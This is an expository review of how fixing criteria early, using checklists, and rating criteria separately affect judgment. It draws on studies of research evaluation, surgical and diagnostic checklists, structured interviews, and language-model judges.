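Stronger evidence for early commitment comes from how people evaluate research. People often fault a study's methods when its results contradict their beliefs. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) tested whether commitment would prevent this. The dissertation's last experiment had 1,514 participants with an average age of 51.

Participants first said whether they thought home care or day care was better for children, then evaluated two studies with opposing results. One study had randomly assigned children to home care or day care, and the other had used statistical matching, which compares children who are similar in other respects. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before learning either study's results.

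Without that commitment, participants thought more highly of whichever study supported their existing belief. With it, Ebersole found no relation between participants' initial beliefs and their evaluations of the evidence, and participants changed their beliefs more in response to what they read.

Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data and confirmed the effect, although their text says that commitment "eliminated" the pull of prior beliefs while their summary table says "attenuated". The difference matters. Their test of people's final beliefs amounts to fitting the equation

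final belief = a + b·(prior belief) + c·(committed) + d·(prior belief × committed)

where "committed" is 1 for participants who committed early and 0 for the rest. The pull of prior beliefs is b without commitment and b + d with it. A negative d shows that commitment weakened the pull, but only a total of zero would show that it had eliminated it, and failing to detect a pull doesn't prove that there is none. Zero isn't the ideal for final beliefs anyway, since a sensible person doesn't discard everything she knew before on reading two new studies. It makes more sense as an ideal for the ratings of the methods.

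The reanalysis also separated beliefs from hopes. Some parents and future parents believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope that day care would come out well. Their evaluations followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. Apparently a judge can lean toward a conclusion just by expecting it, without having a personal stake in it, which makes the finding more relevant to language models.

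*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments on political topics, with a total of 4,010 participants. One group rated the quality of a study's methods before seeing its results, and the other rated it afterwards. Assignment was random, so the early ratings show how people with the same politics would have rated the methods without knowing the results. In all four experiments, participants who knew the results let their prior beliefs affect their ratings more. They tended to mark down studies they disliked more than they marked up studies they liked.

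A surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a method. If a thermometer in your kitchen reads 60 degrees Celsius, you have reason to suspect it's faulty. Some of the gap between the early and late ratings could therefore reflect sensible caution. But Celniker found that partisans' feelings affected their ratings separately from their expectations, which caution alone wouldn't explain. This conflicts with the child care result, where wishes made no difference. Perhaps politics arouses stronger feelings than child care, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

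Celniker's participants fixed their criteria early and also gave their ratings without knowing the result, which protected both the weights and the ratings from being influenced by it. An employer can get some of this protection by removing names from applications, but a teacher has to read an essay to grade it, so fixing the criteria first may be the most she can do.

What people commit to also matters. In Ebersole's earlier experiments, people predicted their scores on hard anagrams either before or after the task. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual scores and revised their opinion of their verbal ability more. The others could adjust their "prediction" to fit the result. However, economists have found that people who must write down an estimate before getting more information end up with less accurate beliefs, apparently because they want to stay consistent.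 A judge who writes down criteria early should therefore avoid writing down a tentative verdict with them.

### What counts as early for a language model

Few researchers have directly tested the effect of having a judge model fix its criteria before it sees the answers. A direct test would have a model write one rubric before seeing the answers and another after seeing them, then apply both to the same pairs of answers. Most published comparisons instead vary who wrote the rubric, or whether the judge had one. So there is little direct evidence on whether fixing a rubric early makes a model less likely to favour the first answer it reads, the longer answer, or a job applicant of a particular gender or race.

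Some methods have the model write criteria before its verdict but after it has seen the candidates. *RM-R1*, for example, trains judges to write a rubric first, but the prompt already contains both answers. These judges are in the same position as the participants who rated the importance of education after reading about an educated man. One prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* avoids this problem by showing the model only the user's request.

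Fixing the criteria early is easier to enforce for models than for people. A developer can have a model write the rubric from the request alone, then have a model score the answers with that rubric in a fresh session. An interviewer who has already met the candidates can't forget them while drafting the criteria.

The police chief design could also be used to test models. An experimenter could give a model two answers, A and then B, ask for a weighted rubric, and repeat the request with the order reversed. If the weights moved toward the strengths of whichever answer came first, the model would be fitting its criteria to that answer. The same experiment could vary only the length of an answer or only the name on a job application.

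A rubric can be biased even if a model writes it without seeing the answers. For example, a rubric that rewards "thorough coverage" may favour long answers in every comparison. Fixing the criteria early prevents a judge from changing them to suit a particular candidate, but it doesn't correct criteria that were wrong from the start.

### Discovering criteria while grading

The main argument against fixing criteria early is that people often don't know what they want until they see examples. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners using a tool for checking language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so it may not have been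 possible to write a complete list in advance.

A manager grading a chatbot's replies to customers might start with a list that covers politeness and accuracy, then see a reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer and add a rule against unauthorised promises. The rule is a good one, and she might never have thought of it without seeing that reply. But replies she graded earlier may have broken the same rule, so her old and new grades aren't comparable until she checks those replies again.

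A single criterion added late could be a discovery or an excuse. The manager's new rule and a biased employer's sudden interest in law degrees both appear after the judge has seen the case, and both come with a plausible reason. The difference should show over many cases, because real discoveries will sometimes count against the candidate the judge was leaning toward, while excuses will nearly always help that candidate.

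More recent work with models supports the idea that examples help. *Support Vector Rubrics* found that criteria worked better when they came from comparing two answers than when they described a good response in general. The judge later compared different answers, so it had no chance to tailor the criteria to a favourite.

Writing good criteria doesn't always require examples. People wrote the human rubrics in RubricBench without seeing the answers, and those rubrics worked about as well as the learned criteria. But writing them took more care than most graders can give to a single question.

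### The price of a poor first list

Fixing the criteria early makes omissions permanent, and the finding that business students forgot roughly half of what mattered to them suggests that omissions are common. The harm depends on what is missing. If the instructor with the two bridge reports forgets to list costs but keeps her other weights in proportion, report B still wins, by 7.3 to 6.4. If she also forgets evidence, the only criteria left are answering the question (weight 0.6) and clarity (0.4), and report A wins by 7.8 to 6.8. A rule against changing the list would then stop her from correcting the result, even if she noticed while reading that maintenance costs were missing.

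Models can lose accuracy in the same way. GPT-OSS-120B dropped 8.5 points on general benchmarks when it used its own rubrics, which shows how much accuracy a capable judge can lose when it is held to a mediocre list. However, this result doesn't separate the effect of fixing the list early from the effect of using a list at all.

Fixing the criteria early helps more the further the judge would otherwise have adjusted them to suit a candidate. Participants in the large police chief study showed no overall shift, so fixing the criteria would have done little to prevent this, and any gaps in the list would still have done harm. Early fixing makes most sense when the judge has a strong prior opinion or knows the candidates, and when there has been time to test the list.

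A judge is less likely to leave out an important criterion if she tries a draft on old cases, adds whatever it lacks, and freezes it before the new candidates arrive. If she still discovers one late, she can add it, rescore every candidate, and report the verdict both with and without the addition. Tierney and colleagues made a similar late addition to their own study. They had meant to check whether sexist beliefs predicted how people rated the two applicants, but accidentally left that simple analysis out of the preregistration. They ran it anyway and disclosed the omission, so readers can give less weight to their finding that people who rejected sexist beliefs tended to favour Karen.

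## Checklists in surgery and diagnosis

A judge with a good list of criteria can still skip some of them. Medicine is a good place to study this because doctors and nurses often skip steps they all agree are necessary, and hospitals record the deaths and infections that may follow.

An action checklist in medicine reminds staff of steps they already know, such as counting the sponges at the end of an operation. A diagnostic checklist helps a doctor who doesn't yet know what is wrong, either by listing illnesses that could explain the symptoms or by prompting her to question her own reasoning. A judge's rubric is like an action checklist if she knows how to check every item, and like a diagnostic checklist if the hard part is thinking of what might be wrong.

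### The WHO checklist in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses to confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are physical checks, such as whether the surgical site is marked. Others require team members to talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss.

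The researchers compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, including giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after, so they still often missed steps.

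If the checklist worked only by preventing omissions, complications should have fallen most where teams began completing more of the steps. The results from single hospitals fit this only in part:

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Site 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
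| Site 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| Site 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| All eight | 34.2% | 56.7% | 11.0% | 7.0% |

Site 5 improved despite its zeros for completing all six steps. Its teams almost never assessed the patient's airway in the required way, so they could not complete the full set, but they went from giving antibiotics on time in 30% of cases to 96%, and from never counting sponges to counting them in 92%. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. It is harder to explain why complications fell by two-fifths at Site 1, where teams already did nearly everything the researchers measured. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results,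 but the staff knew about the project whether or not anyone was watching.

A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Haynes and colleagues didn't randomly assign operating rooms to use the checklist because staff would have carried its habits from one room to another. They argue that the study lasted less than a year, too short for a general improvement in surgery to explain so large a drop. That is reasonable for complications, but the drop in deaths is less certain because it is based on fewer than 60 deaths in the first period and just over 30 in the second. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

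### Ontario's hospitals adopt the checklist

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one around that time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three. Chance alone would produce a significant change, in either direction, in about five of the 101 hospitals.

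Poor compliance is one possible explanation. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a nurse can mark a checklist as complete even when the team has rushed through it or skipped the discussion. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, whose editorial appears in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, doubted these figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist but not among the rest. That comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit because a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish the checklist.

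Training is another possible explanation, since handing out a checklist may achieve little by itself. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Several of the WHO study's researchers later built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina because, as Berry, Edmondson and colleagues explain in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, surgical teams have to change their behaviour to use the checklist effectively.

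Surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, which would make a useless checklist look effective in a before-and-after study. This trend could account for some of the gains in studies that found checklists helpful. It is a poor explanation for Ontario's result, because it would not hide the benefits of a useful checklist.

The Ontario study was also large enough to detect a proportional drop in deaths like the one in the WHO study, which would have cut its death rate from 0.71% to about 0.38%. It was less able to detect a small effect. Its confidence interval runs from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. The observed fall, if real, amounts to six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would be well worth having from something as cheap as a checklist. Ontario's patients had less to gain, since 61% of them went home on the day of surgery, compared with about 10% in the WHO study. But among those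 who stayed in hospital, deaths fell by about the same proportion as among Ontario patients overall, from 1.71% to 1.58%, and that fall wasn't significant either.

### Later evidence on action checklists

Reviews of later studies haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in complications after surgery. In one American study of 6,935 patients from that review, wound infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. The study checked seven kinds of surgery separately, so one large drop is weak evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies, none of which assigned the checklist at random. In a Scottish study it includes, surgical deaths fell by 36.6%, but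 over several years in which other things may have improved too.

The evidence that checklists prevent omissions is stronger than the evidence that they prevent deaths. Becker's ASC Review reports an experiment led by the surgeon Atul Gawande, in which 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of the scenarios and worked from memory in the other half. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. Because each team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap.

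How much a patient gains from this depends on how often staff skipped the step before and how much skipping it matters:

harm prevented = (omission rate without the list − omission rate with it) × harm per omission

Teams in the WHO study failed to give antibiotics on time in 44% of cases before the checklist and 17% after it. Suppose each failure adds five percentage points to the risk of infection. The checklist would then prevent 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 infections per 100 operations. In a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time in 98% of cases, it could prevent at most 0.1 infections per 100 operations. The same checklist can therefore help one hospital a lot and another very little, even if both use it faithfully.

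### Catheter infections in intensive care

Intensive-care units often give drugs through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart and can carry bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 units, mostly in Michigan, to promote five practices:

- washing hands
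- using full sterile barriers while inserting the catheter
- cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
- avoiding the groin as the insertion site
- removing catheters that the patient no longer needs

Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections in that period. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the 18-month follow-up. Nearly half of the units had no figures from before the programme, but the 53 units with continuous data improved more than the rest.

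The checklist was one part of a package, though people often credit it for this improvement. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Each unit had a cart with the necessary supplies and received regular reports of its own infection rate, and staff discussed on daily rounds which catheters to remove. Reminding staff to use chlorhexidine helps only if the ward has it, and before the project only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it in their carts. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test the parts of the package separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

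Stronger evidence has since supported the package as a whole. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to start the programme early or late. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter days in the hospitals that started first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those that were only just beginning.

England tried to repeat the success. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *‘Matching Michigan’* that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, about the level Michigan had reached. But units still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also declined, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme.

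Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing English units to find out why the programme had added so little. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five did more of what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The recommended practices had been official policy since 2007, two years before the programme began, so staff had fewer omissions left to correct. Many also resented what they saw as another order from the government. In Michigan, by contrast, the list had been new to the units, and their staff met regularly and compared results.

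A trial in Brazil tested a broader checklist for daily rounds in intensive care, along with goal-setting and reminders to clinicians. The Hospitalist reports that deaths in hospital didn't change and that the programme had only limited success in changing patients' care. The lack of change in deaths is much less surprising given how limited the change in care was, and it remains unclear whether patients would have benefited if staff had followed the checklist more closely.

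### Lists of biases and lists of illnesses

Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never consider it or because they settle on another too soon. A general debiasing checklist is meant to prevent this, whatever the patient's symptoms. One example is TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors (influences on the doctor's own judgment). *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of research on diagnostic error, describes it as a way to make doctors question their first idea.

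The alternative to a general checklist is a differential diagnosis checklist, which names the illnesses that could cause a particular complaint. It takes more work to produce because chest pain and dizziness need different lists, but it has done better in trials. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier experiments found no substantial reduction in errors from general checklists, while a 2013 experiment by Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda found that a list of candidate diagnoses helped on difficult cases.

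Kämmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests, such as an X-ray or a recording of heart sounds. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before choosing one. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers told these students that the answer might not be on the list.

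| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| List with the right answer | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| List without the right answer | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

Telling students to consider alternatives raised accuracy by four points, which could be chance. Giving them a list that included the right diagnosis raised it by 26 points. Students with the list wrote down the right diagnosis as one of their possibilities 89% of the time, compared with 69% for students without a list. The gain didn't come from ordering more tests or considering more possibilities, since both groups wrote down about the same number of diagnoses, between three and four per case.

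The general instruction may have failed because a reminder can help people recall only what they already know. Business students in Bond and colleagues' experiments added several objectives to their lists after being warned only that they had probably forgotten some, but they were recalling their own wishes. A medical student who doesn't know that an illness can cause breathlessness won't think of it however hard she reflects. Kämmer and colleagues suspect that gaps in knowledge explain many of the errors.

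Lists of specific content don't always help either. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology and another study in which a checklist of symptoms made no difference. In the Canadian work, doctors used the list to check a diagnosis they had already made. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) reports that this reduced errors in reading heart tracings and examining heart valves. *Diagnostic Errors* (2022) found no significant benefit from differential diagnosis checklists among trainees in oral and facial surgery, possibly because the trainees would have thought of the listed conditions anyway.

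### When the answer is not on the list

The students whose list lacked the right diagnosis scored six points below the control group, but that drop may be due to chance. After adjustment for case difficulty, the estimated loss is three points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of nine. The effect on the students' confidence is clearer. Both versions of the list raised it by about ten points after adjustment, although only one made the students more accurate. A doctor who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis may be slower to order another test or ask a colleague.

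An incomplete list can still be worth using. Suppose it contains the right diagnosis for a share p of patients. On the experiment's figures, it raises average accuracy when

0.75p + 0.43(1 − p) > 0.49

which holds whenever p is above about 19%. Even if a missing answer really costs 15 points, the list comes out ahead once it covers about 40% of patients. Any competent list for a common complaint should do better than that. The average conceals who pays, however, because any loss falls entirely on patients with illnesses that the list leaves out, often the rare ones that doctors already tend to miss. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more complete list in the same way. Students who knew that the answer might be missing had reason to look beyond the list, and doctors who have found a list right for years may stop doing so.

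Unlike a list of illnesses to consider, a checklist of requirements gives clinicians more reasons to reject a diagnosis, which can lead them to miss real disorders. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists assessed written cases of possible mental disorders. Compared with therapists relying on their own judgment, those with checklists made fewer diagnoses where no disorder was present, but they missed more real disorders and were more confident.

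People who grade written answers also do badly with the wrong checklist, as Zhang and colleagues' human evaluators did with rubrics written by a model. The medical students' results suggest that warning graders about gaps in a checklist won't stop them from becoming more confident.

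## Rating one criterion at a time

Even with a good list of criteria, a judge can score every item from one overall impression. Suppose an interviewer likes an applicant within the first minute and then gives high marks for reliability, initiative and teamwork. All three marks may reflect that first impression. Rating each criterion separately is meant to prevent this, and employers have tested it for decades in structured interviews. The evidence for judge models is newer, and the results of two 2026 studies conflict on whether separate rating makes verdicts more accurate.

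### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence and character, and the ratings were more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be.

Such correlations are weak evidence because good qualities often do go together. A student who argues well usually spells well too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided the problem by keeping the qualities constant. They filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students didn't notice that how much they liked him had affected these judgments.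 Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

Halo does the most damage when someone adds up the marks. If each rating has a typical error σ, and the errors on any two criteria correlate at ρ, the average of k ratings has a typical error of

σ · √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

If the errors in four criterion ratings are uncorrelated, averaging the ratings halves the error. If the errors correlate at 0.6, averaging reduces the error by only 16%, about as much as averaging 1.4 independent ratings would. If they correlate perfectly, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all.

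### How a structured interview works

Suppose a clinic is hiring a receptionist. A full structured interview goes like this:

1. Analyse the job. The clinic watches receptionists at work and asks their supervisors for stories of things going well or badly. If half the bad stories involve angry patients, handling anger becomes a criterion.
2. Write one or two questions for each criterion, and ask every applicant the same ones in the same order. Many begin "tell me about a time when", so that applicants describe what they did and not what they believe in.
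3. Give each question an anchored scale, which describes a typical answer for several of the marks. For the angry patient, an applicant who argued back gets 1. One who stayed polite but passed the patient to a colleague gets 3, and one who found out what had gone wrong and explained what would happen next gets 5.
4. Mark each answer before asking the next question. If there is a panel, its members mark alone before they talk.
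5. Combine the marks, usually by adding or averaging them.

An unstructured interview has none of these steps. The interviewer chats, follows up whatever seems interesting, and comes away with an overall view.

Marking each answer right after hearing it keeps later answers from affecting earlier marks, but an applicant who answers the first question brilliantly may still get a generous mark on the fifth. The anchored scale limits this effect because the interviewer has to find a description that fits the answer. A panel can limit it further by giving each criterion to a different interviewer. Graders of written work can rate everyone on one criterion before starting the next, as the instructor did with the two bridge reports.

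### How well interviews predict job performance

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard current estimates, based on a reworking of earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares these estimates with those in a widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. The validities measure how strongly results from a selection method are related to later or current job performance.

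| Interview | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation across settings | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

These figures can be converted into the chance that, of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher rating will do the job better. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity. It is 64% for a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and 56% for an unstructured one with a validity of 0.19, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

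The spread in validity across settings matters as much as the average. In a tenth of settings, a structured interview has a validity below 0.18, no better than the average unstructured one. Structuring an interview therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, and an employer who skips the job analysis or writes vague rating anchors may gain nothing from it.

### The dispute over range restriction

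The 2022 estimates are lower partly because of newer data and partly because of a change in a statistical correction. An employer wants to know how well an interview would sort all the applicants, but can only measure the performance of people who got the job. If the interview helped decide who that was, they will have similar interview scores, and the correlation among them will be weaker than it would be among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. The usual correction is

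corrected r = U·r / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where r is the observed correlation and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people studied. With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected validity is 0.36.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the value of U that earlier meta-analyses put into it. Researchers can usually calculate U only in predictive studies, which interview applicants and measure their performance later. In about 80% of studies, however, researchers test the interview on current employees, who were hired another way. The interview has done little to narrow that group, so U is usually close to 1. Earlier meta-analyses took the large U from the predictive studies and applied it to every study.

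Suppose ten studies each find a correlation of 0.25, and that U is 1.5 in two of them and 1.05 in the other eight. Correcting each study with its own U gives an average of 0.28, while using 1.5 for all ten gives 0.36.

Sackett and colleagues therefore make no correction where they see no sound basis for estimating U. Critics object that many of the new figures are in effect uncorrected, that the argument depends on an assumption about which kinds of study went into the old meta-analyses, and that the revision involves too many subjective decisions. The critics are right about the direction of the remaining error, since a U slightly above 1 still requires a slight correction. The true validities may be somewhat higher than the 2022 figures, though probably well below the 1998 ones.

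Much of this argument is about intelligence tests, whose estimated validity fell from 0.51 to 0.31, leaving structured interviews at the top of the list. Structured interviews are ahead of unstructured ones in both sets of figures, by 0.13 in the old and 0.23 in the new.

The averages don't show how much of that lead comes from rating the answers separately, because a structured interview also has better questions, the same questions for everyone, and a scale with examples. Any of these could account for much of the difference.

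### An interview that made predictions worse

An unstructured interview can make predictions less accurate, even though a validity of 0.19 suggests that it provides a little information. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict the semester grades of two fellow students. The predictors saw background information on both, including their past grades, and interviewed one of them. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed.

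In one condition, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The interviewee secretly chose between the answers by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in the question, so the answers were effectively random. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently as those who had heard honest answers. In another experiment, students said they would rather have a random interview than no interview.

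Dana and colleagues attribute the harm to dilution, in which a judge gives weight to worthless information and therefore less weight to useful information. Suppose past grades correlate at 0.6 with future grades, and a judge gives equal weight to past grades and to an impression unrelated to either. The combined score correlates with future grades at only 0.6/√2, or about 0.42.

This is a hard test for an interview, because past grades predict future grades unusually well and the interviewers were amateurs. If a manager knows nothing else about an applicant, there is no other information for the interview to dilute. But most employers do have other information, such as a work sample or a test score, and a pleasant half-hour conversation can easily outweigh it.

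### Intuition after the ratings

One response is to leave out overall impressions, as Kahneman originally meant to do in the Israeli army interview. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls that the interviewers disliked asking a fixed series of factual questions about each recruit's past and complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to score the six traits exactly as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give a score from 1 to 5. This last score predicted the commanding officers' evaluations, which came in some months later, about as well as the six trait scores together.

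Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony later designed the mediating assessments protocol, a board procedure that also delays intuitive judgment until the separate scores are in. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of a decision. A company considering a takeover might assess the target's finances, its managers and how well the two firms would fit together. Ideally, different people prepare the assessments from the facts, so that bad news about the finances can't influence the report on the managers.

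The evidence for delaying intuition in this way is weaker than the procedure's popularity suggests. The late impression in the army interviews was informative, but the results don't show that the delay was the reason. The earlier interviewers, whose overall ratings had predicted little, had also asked different questions, so the later ones may have had better information when they formed their impressions. A better test would give interviewers the same structured questions and randomly assign them to record an overall impression either before or after the separate scores.

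The army data also support giving intuition a smaller role than the protocol does. The best predictions came from combining the impression with the average score, which treats the impression as one more score. Under the protocol, a board can overrule all its scores if its members feel strongly enough. The students in Dana and colleagues' study were also free to overrule past grades and used that freedom badly, though they had never rated anything separately first.

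The practical case for delaying intuition is stronger. Kahneman's interviewers accepted the six ratings once they could add their own overall judgment at the end, and an impression formed that late may reflect something that none of the criteria cover.

### Halo and interference in judge models

Judge models show halo too, though perhaps no more than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. After statistically removing the effects of each essay's quality and each judge's severity, Sunkavalli found that the leftover errors on different skills still correlated. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

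Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the humans had rated different essays on different traits. When he compared them on the same essays and traits, the models had less halo. On one set of essays, the median model's halo score was 0.19, and the two humans' scores were 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median model's score was 0.37, and the humans' were 0.53 and 0.59. He still regards the question as open because the human scores changed a great deal with the details of the calculation.

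When six cheaper models scored each skill in its own call, with no record of the other scores, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six models. Separate calls isolate the ratings better than any human interviewer can, because the model starts each rating without having made the others. But it still reads the whole essay every time, so elegant prose can raise the essay's score for argument.

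Judging criteria together can also raise some ratings and lower others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for a change in the verdict on one item caused by the other items on the list. In one example, a model scored an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together with a third criterion. On medical conversations with up to ten items each, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B gave exactly the same set of verdicts separately and together only 36% of the time.

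The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the model gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual items. If the changes fell at random, a list of ten would stay completely unchanged only 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). But the changes were more than ordinary noise, since repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time. They also grew with the length of the list. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

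A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. The same paper compared both sets of verdicts on the medical conversations with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, one item at a time | Agreement with GPT-4.1, whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they read the whole list. The researchers also trained the judges to give the same verdicts on a whole list as on single items. This made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but its whole-list agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these results don't prove that the whole-list verdicts were better, but they do show that consistency between the two methods is a poor substitute for checking which one is right.

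### Item by item or the whole list

Two studies checked item-by-item and whole-list judging against reference labels and got different results. In *RubricEval*, item-by-item judging was clearly better. With reasoning before each verdict, Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% item by item and 69.9% with the whole list, while GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% and 70.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used three newer judges to compare the methods on nine sets of material, such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods scored within five points of each other. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference, two in favor of each method.

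| | *RubricEval* | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Items tested | Only those on which judges had disagreed | Samples of whole benchmarks |
| Average list length | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Advantage of item-by-item judging | 7.5 and 11.7 points | −1.5, −1.4 and −0.3 points |

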